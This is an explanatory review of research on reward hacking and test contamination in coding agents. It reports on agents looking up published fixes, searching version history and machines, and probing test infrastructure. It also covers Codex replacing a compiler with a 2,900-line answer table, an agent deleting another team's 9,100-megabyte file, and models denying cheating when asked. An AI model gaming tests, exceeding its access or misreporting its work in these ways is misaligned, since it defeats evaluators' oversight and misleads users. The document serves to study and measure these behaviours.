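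A model can also see test problems during reinforcement learning. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained Qwen2-7B with GRPO on 640 problems, including 64 from MATH-500, and held out another 64 MATH-500 problems. They then tested whether the model's loss on the reference solutions could separate the two groups of 64. The AUROC was 0.494, no better than chance. When they instead fine-tuned the same model on the reference solutions, the AUROC reached 0.908 after two passes.

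The difference arises because the reward in the reinforcement learning run depended on the model's final answer and its format, not on the text of the reference solution. The loss on that text rose by about the same amount for both groups, so a test based on the text's probability couldn't detect the training.

The model's accuracy did show a possible effect of training on the problems. It rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the problems used in training and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the held-out problems. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 15.9 for the final gap. More than half of the increase came from the fall on the held-out problems, so this is only modest evidence that training on the problems helped.

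A score near 0.5 in this design also does not rule out pretraining contamination. If the base model had already seen all of MATH-500, both groups would be equally familiar to it, and the score could still be near 0.5. Comparing the two halves of an ID-disjoint split has the same limitation.

Researchers are looking for other traces that reinforcement learning might leave. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark called RL-MIA, which places half of the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 questions in a training set so that auditors can try to identify them. Dai and colleagues propose less varied reasoning on a problem as a sign that the model has practised it. *LaRA* (2026) looks for differences in the model's internal layers, which requires access to the weights. After reinforcement learning, one kind of audit may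 therefore miss a memorized problem that another kind could detect.

### Why convicting is easier than clearing

An audit can establish that a model has seen a problem if the model reproduces even one long, hard-to-guess passage from it exactly. Showing that the model has not seen the problem would require ruling out every reworded copy, every partial memory and any recollection that a different prompt might elicit.

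In an invented example, a model has memorized half the problems in a test set. An audit flags 40% of the memorized problems and 1% of the others. A flagged problem then has a 98% chance of having been memorized, since 0.20/(0.20 + 0.005) ≈ 0.98. An unflagged problem still has a 38% chance, since 0.30/(0.30 + 0.495) ≈ 0.38.

The same weakness limits how much filtering can correct a measured hacking rate. In the earlier example, the model recalled 60 of 100 problems and hacked on 5% of those and 45% of the rest, for a measured rate of 21%. If an audit found and removed 24 of the recalled problems, 36 would remain alongside the 40 others. The measured rate would rise to only 26%, about a fifth of the way from 21% to the 45% the researcher wants to measure.

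The flagged problems are still useful because the model almost certainly knows them. A researcher could test directly whether familiarity reduces hacking by comparing the model's hacking rate on these problems with its rate on new problems of similar difficulty.

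## Does a fresh problem stop an agent from looking up the answer?

A fresh problem prevents a model from remembering the answer, but an agent with internet access may still find it. Suppose a model's training ended in April, a project's developers fixed a bug in May, and a researcher tests the model on that bug in June. The model can't have memorized the fix, but the fix has been online for a month. If T_m is the latest date of the model's training data, s_p the date on which the solution became public and r the date of the test, a fresh problem still allows this kind of run-time leakage when

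$$T_m < s_p < r$$

Every task built from a public bug fix meets the second half of this condition, because the fix exists before the task does. Contest problems meet it as soon as contestants post their solutions.

An agent can also find the answer without the web. A project's files may come with a version history that includes later changes, or the machine may hold a newer copy of the same software.

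A looked-up answer, like a remembered one, passes the hidden tests and can lower the measured hacking rate. Looking up the answer can also itself be a hack. NIST, the US standards agency that published Hamin and Edelman's post, counts a shortcut as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt didn't forbid it and regardless of what the model understood. By that definition, a loophole also makes comparisons unfair, because it penalizes models that do the task as intended.

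### Published fixes and original tasks

In the NVIDIA study *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models as coding agents on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from public projects in nine programming languages, and their fixes are online. DeepSWE has 113 original tasks in 91 projects, so there should be no published fixes to find. The researchers removed later changes from each project's version history and ran every task three times with network access and three times without.

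Three judge models then read the full log of each run, including the agent's reasoning, and looked for four sources of shortcuts:

- *Upstream*: the project's current code or discussions on the web, including downloaded copies.
- *Local history*: later changes left in the version history on the machine.
- *Memory*: code that the agent reconstructs from its training.
- *Other*: anything else, such as a newer copy of the software elsewhere on the machine.

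For each source, the judges decided by majority vote whether the agent had tried the shortcut and whether the shortcut had helped. The judges were the same three models as the agents, so each model voted on its own runs.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent | Published fixes, network on | Published fixes, network off | Original tasks, network on | Original tasks, network off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
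| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | tried a shortcut | 60.7% | 58.7% | 89.1% | 86.7% |
| | passed with a shortcut's help | 35.7% | 15.2% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | tried a shortcut | 84.7% | 83.3% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| | passed with a shortcut's help | 63.9% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | tried a shortcut | 90.1% | 91.0% | 74.6% | 73.5% |
| | passed with a shortcut's help | 72.1% | 26.3% | 3.8% | 0% |

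With network access, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried a shortcut in 90.1% of runs on published fixes and 74.6% of runs on original tasks with unpublished answers, a relative drop of 17%. The share of runs it passed with the help of a shortcut dropped by 95%, from 72.1% to 3.8%. DeepSeek's model tried shortcuts more often on the original tasks, but they seldom worked. Tasks with unpublished answers therefore protect the score far more than they discourage agents from trying shortcuts.

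The original tasks were also harder, but that explains little of the gap. Qwen's model passed 62.2% of its runs on them, compared with 89.6% on published fixes, so fewer shortcuts could have ended in a pass. However, the share of runs in which a shortcut helped, whether or not the agent passed, also fell, from 79.2% to 7.4%.

### Why a sealed environment can't block memory

Turning off the network reduced Qwen's shortcut-aided passes on published fixes from 72.1% to 26.3% of runs. Nearly all the remaining successful shortcuts came from memory. The judges found successful recall in 33.9% of runs with the network off, compared with 20.7% with it on. Sealing the environment can't remove what a model remembers, which is stored in its weights, the learned numbers that produce its output.

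Fresh problems stop an agent from looking up the answer. On fresh problems with the network off, the judges saw Qwen's model try to use remembered code in only 2.1% of runs, and it never helped. Neither Qwen's model nor GLM-5.3-Flash passed any of these problems with the help of a shortcut.

DeepSeek's model is an exception. The judges found that recall helped it in 24.0% of its sealed runs on original tasks, where there should have been no fix to remember. It may have recalled related code from the same projects, or the judges may have been wrong. In 25.1% of those runs, they disagreed about whether a shortcut had succeeded.

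Recall is hard to judge because the only evidence is what the agent writes in its reasoning, and a model can recall a fix without mentioning it. Two of the researchers checked 100 of Qwen's sealed runs on published fixes. The judges had counted a successful shortcut in 30 of them. The researchers agreed on 12 of those and found 12 others that the judges had missed. The totals were close, at 30 and 24, but only 12 runs were in both counts.

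*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent exploits one, without a judge. This method can't detect what a model remembers.

### Telling the agent not to look

Ludwig and colleagues also tested an instruction that asked for an original solution, prohibited each shortcut, including recalling code from training, and warned that the evaluators would discard any solution that used outside help. With the network on, Qwen's attempts on published fixes fell from 90.1% to 13.8% of runs, and its shortcut-aided passes fell from 72.1% to 5.7%. Its overall pass rate fell from 89.6% to 76.9%, the same rate as with the network off and no instruction. On the original tasks, attempts fell to between 0.9% and 10.3% across the three models.

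The standard prompt neither allowed nor forbade looking up the fix. Most attempts stopped once the prompt forbade them, so many of the original ones were probably not deliberate rule-breaking, though they still spoil the measurement under NIST's definition.

The judges may have missed many of the remaining shortcuts. In 100 of Qwen's runs with the instruction and the network on, the judges counted attempts in 21 and successes in 10, while the human reviewers counted 33 of each. These rates may not be typical, because the sample favoured tasks whose results varied between conditions.

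The instruction's effect on memory is even less certain. With the network off, the instruction cut shortcut-aided passes on published fixes by 12 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. If those passes had required recall, the pass rates should have fallen too, but they changed by between −0.1 and +2.1 points. Perhaps the models could solve those tasks without recalling the fix, or perhaps they kept using what they remembered but stopped writing about it, which the judges could not have seen. The disguised-code method of Chen and colleagues could help here, because it makes the familiar code harder to recognize, regardless of what the agent writes.

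Instructions have worked less well in cybersecurity tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced what Kouremetis calls cheat propensity from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under a prompt meant to stop them, though this could be partly chance because each model attempted each task only once per prompt.

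### What agents do when there is nothing to find

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, examined what agents do when the answer is unavailable. The study used 20 tasks from three large open-source projects: Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. Nine models attempted each task three times. They could read the code but not change it, they had no network access, and Gui had removed later changes from the version history.

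Nearly every model still tried to look up the answer. The agents typically began by working honestly and started searching when they got stuck, first in the version history, then in its underlying storage, and then across the rest of the machine. In one run, DeepSeek's model reasoned that the task looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the project's files. It searched the history and the disk and tested the blocked network, then gave up and wrote its own plan.

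Attempts to recover the answer were most common on the hardest problems. No model made one on two of the simplest tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file type to a description. Gui measures difficulty by how much a model's reward varied between tries at a problem, so the problems rated hardest are those that models solve only sometimes. A problem that no model ever solved would get a low difficulty rating, so the finding covers problems near the limit of the models' ability.

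The models differed widely. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Gui flagged every model on one that asked for a repair to the build system, but considers searching the installed software a normal part of that job. The number of other tasks on which each model showed at least one suspicious pattern was:

| Model | Flagged tasks out of 9 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 |
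| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 |

These counts can overstate how often the model hacks, because a task was flagged if the model searched for the answer in any of its three runs. A model that searched in only 20% of its runs would be flagged on about half the tasks (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). Some flags may also be false positives, since a programmer might list the libraries on a machine for many reasons.

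Gui calls the problems "unseen" because they come from a private collection that shares no tasks with public benchmarks. But the fixes are in public code, so the models may have trained on them. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash wrote that it recalled a fix in the current version of FFmpeg and then tried to download the code. Gui counts recall as honest work, whereas Ludwig and colleagues count it as a shortcut. Gui also treats listing a project's entire version history as routine, but Ludwig and colleagues give it as an example of cheating.

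Gui argues that the models learned to search for answers during reinforcement learning, in environments that leaked the answers. This fits the order in which the agents searched, and every model had the same tools and instructions. But the study didn't compare models trained with and without leaky environments, so it can't establish the cause.

For a test of reward hacking, the timing of the searches matters more. If agents search when they get stuck working honestly, fresh problems could make them search more often than familiar ones. In the NVIDIA study, DeepSeek's model fit that prediction, but the other two models tried fewer shortcuts on original tasks than on published fixes.

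### How much looking up the answer raises a score

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, compared scores before and after sealing the environment. Cursor replaced each project's version history with a single starting point and blocked network access except to approved sources of software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

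Cursor sells its own model, Composer 2.5, which competes with Anthropic's. That gives it a reason to publish results that make Claude look worse, but Composer's score fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models hack more, though the GPT models generally had smaller drops. Jain also recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own.

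An AI auditor read 731 of Opus 4.8's runs without knowing which had passed. It found that the agent copied a fix from the public web in 57% of them and from the version history in 9%. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. The pass rate was 87.1%, so about 55% of all runs retrieved the fix and passed. Sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points. If sealing had no other effect, the model could have passed roughly three quarters of that 55% without looking anything up, through either skill or memory. The share of answers an agent looks up can therefore be much larger than the increase in its score from looking them up.

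The 14-point gap is specific to Cursor's set-up. Its copies of the tasks predated an update to SWE-bench that removed later changes from the version history, so other evaluators may find a smaller gap. Jain notes that attempts increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Blocking the network can also remove legitimate help, such as documentation. NIST reports that the evaluation company Scale AI had earlier found that models did about 15% worse on some benchmarks when it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many of the answers.

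Cursor's and Gui's results on Claude Opus 4.8 seem to conflict. Cursor found that the model retrieved fixes in most runs, while Gui found no sign of cheating and concluded that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But the model could get the fixes in Cursor's standard set-up and not in Gui's, and the tasks and prompts also differed. In Gui's 60 runs, the model did not search a sealed machine, which doesn't show that it would ignore an answer it could find with one web search.

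### Do the newest models cheat less?

The technology site TechRadar reported on 6 December 2026 that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. The story, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), covers tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs.

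*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, the older Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Recent models don't always have low rates. Gray Swan's 12 November report on Gemini 4 Hydrogen gives a rate of 18.6%.

The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the leading models mean little. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

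Other recent studies report very different rates, partly because they count different things. For example, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, then counted how many cheated before seeing a teammate's work.

| Study | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ludwig and colleagues | Runs with an attempted shortcut, on published fixes with the network on | 60.7% to 90.1% |
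| Jain | Successful runs that retrieved the fix, for Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% |
| Kouremetis | Successful runs that involved cheating, under the standard prompt | 37.1% |
| Vaid | Agents that cheated in the first round | 33% |

| Gray Swan | Runs that involved cheating, averaged over scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |

Reported cheating rates differ partly because they use different denominators. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5% of runs on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up 37.1% of passes and 15.4% of all runs. The share of all runs is still far above NIST's earlier figure for Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, which Kouremetis gives as 0.3% of logs. NIST found four cases in which a model solved a Cybench task with an answer from the web, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Because there were too many transcripts to read by hand, NIST used AI reviewers with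 a list of known cheating methods for each benchmark and a category for anything else. The two studies used different models, tasks and reviewers, so the rise can't be attributed to the models alone. Asking models whether they cheated can't replace reading the logs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

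Vaid's experiments also show why each run needs a clean workspace. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. A fresh problem doesn't undo that influence if the agent keeps its earlier context. When agents moved to a new problem with no shared record, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

Gray Swan's method has a clear advantage for a held-out test because it keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. But it measures a broader kind of cheating than looking up an answer. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. A model could score well on such tasks and still copy a bug fix from the web when the prompt doesn't forbid it.

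## How do the parts fit together in one test?

Suppose a team has a training method that reduces reward hacking on old LeetCode problems and wants to know whether it also works on problems the base model has not seen. This illustrative design combines published parts. It uses Qwen3-4B and the loophole from the earlier LeetCode experiments, which lets a model pass by defining its own version of the function that runs the tests.

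### State the claim and choose a measure

Li and colleagues offer a suitable method to test. During reinforcement learning, their grader runs a check that takes little compute but that the model can override, then runs the problem's real tests on about a third of the answers that passed. It starts with problems where few of the model's 16 answers passed, because an undetected hack gains the most there. An answer gets 3.5 for passing and 0.5 for failing. A hack that the real tests catch gets −2.5, as far below the failing reward as a pass is above it.

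After this training, the models hacked in 0.1% to 0.3% of their responses to 119 held-out problems. When the researchers chose problems for the real tests in random order, the rate was 49% to 62%. But all these problems predate Qwen3-4B's release, so the model may have seen them in pretraining. The same doubt applies to other methods, such as the one in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which lowered Qwen3-4B's hacking rate from 79.0% to 18.1%.

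The main measure should be the attempt rate, because a correct answer from memory can hide an attempt to cheat. Li and colleagues also tried a milder treatment, running the real tests on every passing answer but giving a caught hack only the ordinary failing reward. On the easiest third of their held-out problems, the resulting models hacked in 0.17% of responses but still overrode the tests in 9.64%. On the hardest third, they hacked in 4.46%.

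The team should also report both the hacking rate and accuracy, because a treatment that leaves a model unable to write working code will reduce hacking too. For hacks that a program can't easily recognize, such as hardcoded outputs, the team needs a judge model and some manual review. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 problems this way.

For each set of problems, let R be the attempt rate of an untreated model minus that of a treated one. The comparison of interest is

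$$D = R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{fresh}}$$

The team might decide in advance to conclude that the method carries over if the 95% interval for D lies entirely between −10 and +10 percentage points. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a very small test would usually show none even if one existed.

### Match the old and fresh problems

Any problem first published after Qwen3-4B's release in April 2025 passes the release-date rule. At the usual rate, LeetCode would have added about 550 problems by early December 2026, about 420 of them medium or hard. Some won't be usable because they repeat old problems or need a special grader, but 300 is a realistic target. The drawback is that the model is over a year and a half old, and newer models may behave differently.

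The old set needs 300 problems that the team has kept out of its reinforcement learning. A random sample would probably be too easy, because Xia and colleagues' results imply that 43% of the medium and hard problems released after July 2024 are hard, compared with 30% of the earlier ones. The label matters because GPT-4o solved 33% of the medium problems in their test set but only 10% of the hard ones. The topic matters too, since GPT-4o solved 63% of simulation problems but only 8% of those involving binary search, the technique behind the median problem.

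The team can therefore pair each fresh problem with an old one that has the same difficulty label, a similar topic and a similar success rate among human contestants. The label alone is too coarse. In the runs where Li and colleagues failed to suppress hacking, the models solved 65% of the problems that LeetCode labels hard, but only 60% of those that were hardest for an earlier version of the model. Some problems labeled hard may be easy for a model because they are famous.

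Both sets of problems also need tests of the same quality. Xia and colleagues confirmed that LeetCode accepted each reference solution, had a language model write simple and then complex inputs, and ran the solution on them to get the correct outputs. The team should build tests for the fresh problems the same way, with the same number of inputs per problem. It should keep the problems that the base model always solves, because the overall test needs some problems that the model may remember.

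The team can check whether the old and fresh problems are equally hard by running a newer model that may have trained on both sets. If it scores much higher on the old set, the fresh problems may still be harder, or the model may have seen more copies of the old ones.

### Screen, disguise and seal

Next, the team screens all 600 problems for recall, for example by checking whether the base model can complete their truncated texts. The fresh problems serve as a control. If the model seems to recall some of them, either the screen produces false positives or the dates are wrong.

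The team then writes a disguised version of every problem, worded differently but solved by the same algorithm. The model has not seen the fresh problems before, so disguising them too shows how much the rewording alone changes its behaviour.

Sealing is simple here because Qwen3-4B writes a single program without tools. The machine that runs the program should have no network connection and no copy of the reference solution.

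### Train several copies of each model

The test compares four kinds of model:

- The *base model* shows how often Qwen3-4B overrides the tests before any of this training.
- The *honest control* goes through the same reinforcement learning with the loophole closed. It shows what accuracy the training can achieve without hacking, and any attempts the detector finds in it are probably false alarms.
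- The *untreated model* trains with the loophole open and no protection.
- The *treated model* trains with the loophole open and the method under test.

One training run per condition is not enough. The milder treatment in Li and colleagues left the attempt rate near the end of training at 43.0%, 1.8% and 15.1% in three runs that differed only in random seed. A team that had run only the second would have reported a success. The average is 20%, but with three runs this variable, the 95% interval extends 52 points either way, well below zero. Ten equally variable runs would reduce that to about 15 points.

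Deng and colleagues found similar variation in when hacking takes over. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times and used five of the runs to predict the median point at which hacking took over in the other five. The average error was 23.5%.

Every trained model takes both tests, so a lucky or unlucky run affects both the old and fresh results and partly cancels out in D. The team should calculate D for each matched pair of treated and untreated runs, then average the results. The 325 runs in Deng and colleagues took about 9,000 GPU hours, or about 28 hours each. At that rate, ten runs of each of the three trained models would take about 830 GPU hours. The total would probably be higher, because some of the runs in Deng and colleagues used a much smaller model.

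The uncertainty also depends on how the hacks are spread across problems. In one of the data sets that Jiang and colleagues used, only 20 problems produced any hacks, and three of those problems accounted for 80% of them. Thousands of responses can therefore provide little more information than a handful of problems, so the team should calculate its confidence intervals by resampling whole problems, not single responses.

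### Fix the comparison in advance

Before training starts, the team writes down the four models, the problems, the measure, the 10-point limit and the number of runs. Li and colleagues recorded each comparison in a dated log before running it, along with a rule for interpreting the result. For 16 of their runs, they also predicted whether the method would suppress hacking. Thirteen predictions were correct, and Li and colleagues describe how each of the other three was wrong.

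Even with their log, the measures they had chosen did not detect that some models were writing much longer answers. They found this only by looking at other data. A team can report such a discovery without weakening the original test, as long as it says which analyses it planned and which it added.

### Read the results

The table shows invented attempt rates for three ways the experiment could turn out. The screen has found signs of recall in 90 of the 300 old problems.

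| Model | Old, recalled | Old, no sign of recall | All old, disguised | Fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and honest control | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Untreated | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Treated, if the reduction holds in both sets | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Treated, if it holds only in the old set | 5% | 5% | 55% | 60% |
| Treated, if it holds only where recall is absent | 80% | 5% | 8% | 6% |

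If the reduction holds in both sets, D is about 1 point. With 300 problems in each set, the choice of problems adds a margin of roughly 6 points either way, so the interval could fit within the 10-point limit if the training runs also agree closely. The team could then say that the method works on new problems of this kind, for this model and this loophole.

If the reduction holds only in the old set, D is 55 points, and the published result on old problems was misleading. In this example the treated model goes back to overriding the tests when the old problems are disguised, so it has probably learned to behave well on problems it recognizes. The low rate on old problems with no sign of recall doesn't contradict this, because recall screens miss many cases. If the rate on the disguised problems had stayed at 5%, the team would need to look for another difference between the sets, such as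 problem style.

The last row is less obvious, but a plausible cause is that a model that remembers the solution may write a correct program and override the tests anyway. Because the program passes the real tests, a treatment that penalizes only wrong programs doesn't discourage the override. Across the whole old set, this treated model attempts to hack 27.5% of the time, so testing on old problems alone would make the method look less effective than it is on new ones. The hacking rate would hide this pattern, because if 95% of the programs for recalled problems were correct, the rate on those problems would be only 4% (80% × 5%).

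Li and colleagues did not see this last pattern with their main method. The treated models overrode the tests in 0.02% of responses on the easiest third of the problems, compared with 0.19% on the hardest third. That is encouraging, but the easy problems aren't necessarily the ones the model remembered, and it may have seen any of the problems before.

### When fresh problems are scarce

The same test on a model released last month would have about 25 fresh LeetCode problems. That is still enough to detect a complete failure. If the treated model attempted hacks on 60% of fresh problems, that would be about 15 of the 25, compared with one or two at 5%. Detecting a smaller difference would require more problems from another source.

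| Source of problems | Cost | Realism | What the model may already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write new tasks | High, since experts must write the tasks, solutions and tests | High | Standard methods and similar tasks |
| A program generates tasks | Low once the program works | Usually low | The type of task, but rarely the particular one |
| People or models alter old tasks | Moderate, since someone must check every change | Depends on the original | The original task and its solution |

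The arithmetic game of Khalifa and colleagues is a good example of generated tasks. It can supply as many new puzzles as an experiment needs for training and testing. But the researchers say it covers only one kind of file access and not web agents or software with many files, so success in the game might not carry over to ordinary programming.

Altered problems are the weakest substitute for fresh ones because the model may still recognize the original. They are more useful for developing the method, so the team can save its few fresh problems for the final measurement. If money allows, newly written tasks are the best addition to that final test. Generated tasks can provide a larger sample, but the team should report their results separately rather than average them with the others.

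### SpecBench as a worked case

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, assembled 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. The reference programs range from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. Each task has a written specification, visible tests that check one feature at a time, and hidden tests that combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that a program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A hidden test then asks for all three in one query. The measure is

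$$\text{gap} = \text{pass rate on visible tests} - \text{pass rate on hidden tests}$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 points on tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the gap at the 90th percentile grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explains only about a fifth of the variation.

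In one case, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form the computer can run. Codex compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that just looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

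Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count these failures in the reward hacking gap but say they aren't deliberate, so the gap doesn't measure how often agents hack. The gap is also imprecise for tasks with few hidden tests. The SQL database task has only 11, so each is worth about nine percentage points.

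More visible tests didn't reliably solve the problem. When the researchers added visible tests that combine features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points.

*SpecBench* is a good model for hidden tests but doesn't provide fresh problems. JSON parsers and C compilers have many public implementations, which an agent may remember. Memory might explain part of the growth with program length, because a model can probably recall a small parser more completely than a whole kernel. *SpecBench* doesn't test this. Changing the specification would be one way to test it, for example by inventing a variant of the database language in which familiar commands behave differently.

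The benchmark also shows that tests can be hidden from one system but not from another. Zhao and colleagues used the compiler task to evaluate a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. But 150 of the hidden tests come from a public test suite that the compiler's developers had used as their target, and the compiler already passed that whole suite. If it passed all 150 again, it passed only about 66% of the other 149, a gap of about 31 points. Most of its failures were on invalid programs, which it accepted when it should have reported an error.

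### Hold out the exploit too

A treated model may learn only to leave one function alone. The LeetCode design uses the same loophole in the treated model's training and tests, so even perfect results on fresh problems wouldn't show that the model has stopped looking for other loopholes. The team needs a second test with a loophole that was absent from training.

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit for this kind of experiment. Each type has its own faulty grader, and a secure grader checks whether the solution is correct. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code, while others are hard even for strong open models. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types and tested them on the other 13.

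When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each successfully used new ones in about 35% of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the grader about 25% of the time, but Qwen did so less than 5% of the time.

This affects the choice of model for the second test. If an untreated Qwen model rarely uses new exploits, a low rate after treatment would not show that the treatment worked. GPT-OSS would be a better choice, but the team would first have to confirm that the untreated version uses the new exploits after reinforcement learning, since EleutherAI got these results with fine-tuning.

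A test can hold out exploits and still use problems the model has already seen. In a later study, EleutherAI used 1,200 problems and divided the exploits into 14 types for training and 10 for testing. It adapted the problems from public collections and kept only those that a DeepSeek model had failed to solve. This filter probably removed many of the most familiar problems, but GPT-OSS could still have seen the rest. A complete test would combine fresh problems with new exploits and also vary the problems and exploits separately, so that researchers could trace a failure to one or the other.

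### What to disclose

Readers can judge whether a test was fresh only if the researchers publish enough about it. The most important details are:

- the exact version of the model, its release date and the latest known date of its training data
- the source and first publication date of each problem and its solution, and how the researchers established those dates
- how they matched the old and fresh sets, and any differences that remained
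- the results of the recall screens on both sets
- the definition of a hack, the denominator, and the attempt rate as well as the hacking rate
- the exploits that appeared in training, and whether descriptions of the test exploits were already public
- what the model could reach during the test, including the network, leftover files and version history
- every training run, including the failures, and how many versions of the method they tried on the fresh problems
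- the plan they wrote before the test, with its date and every departure from it
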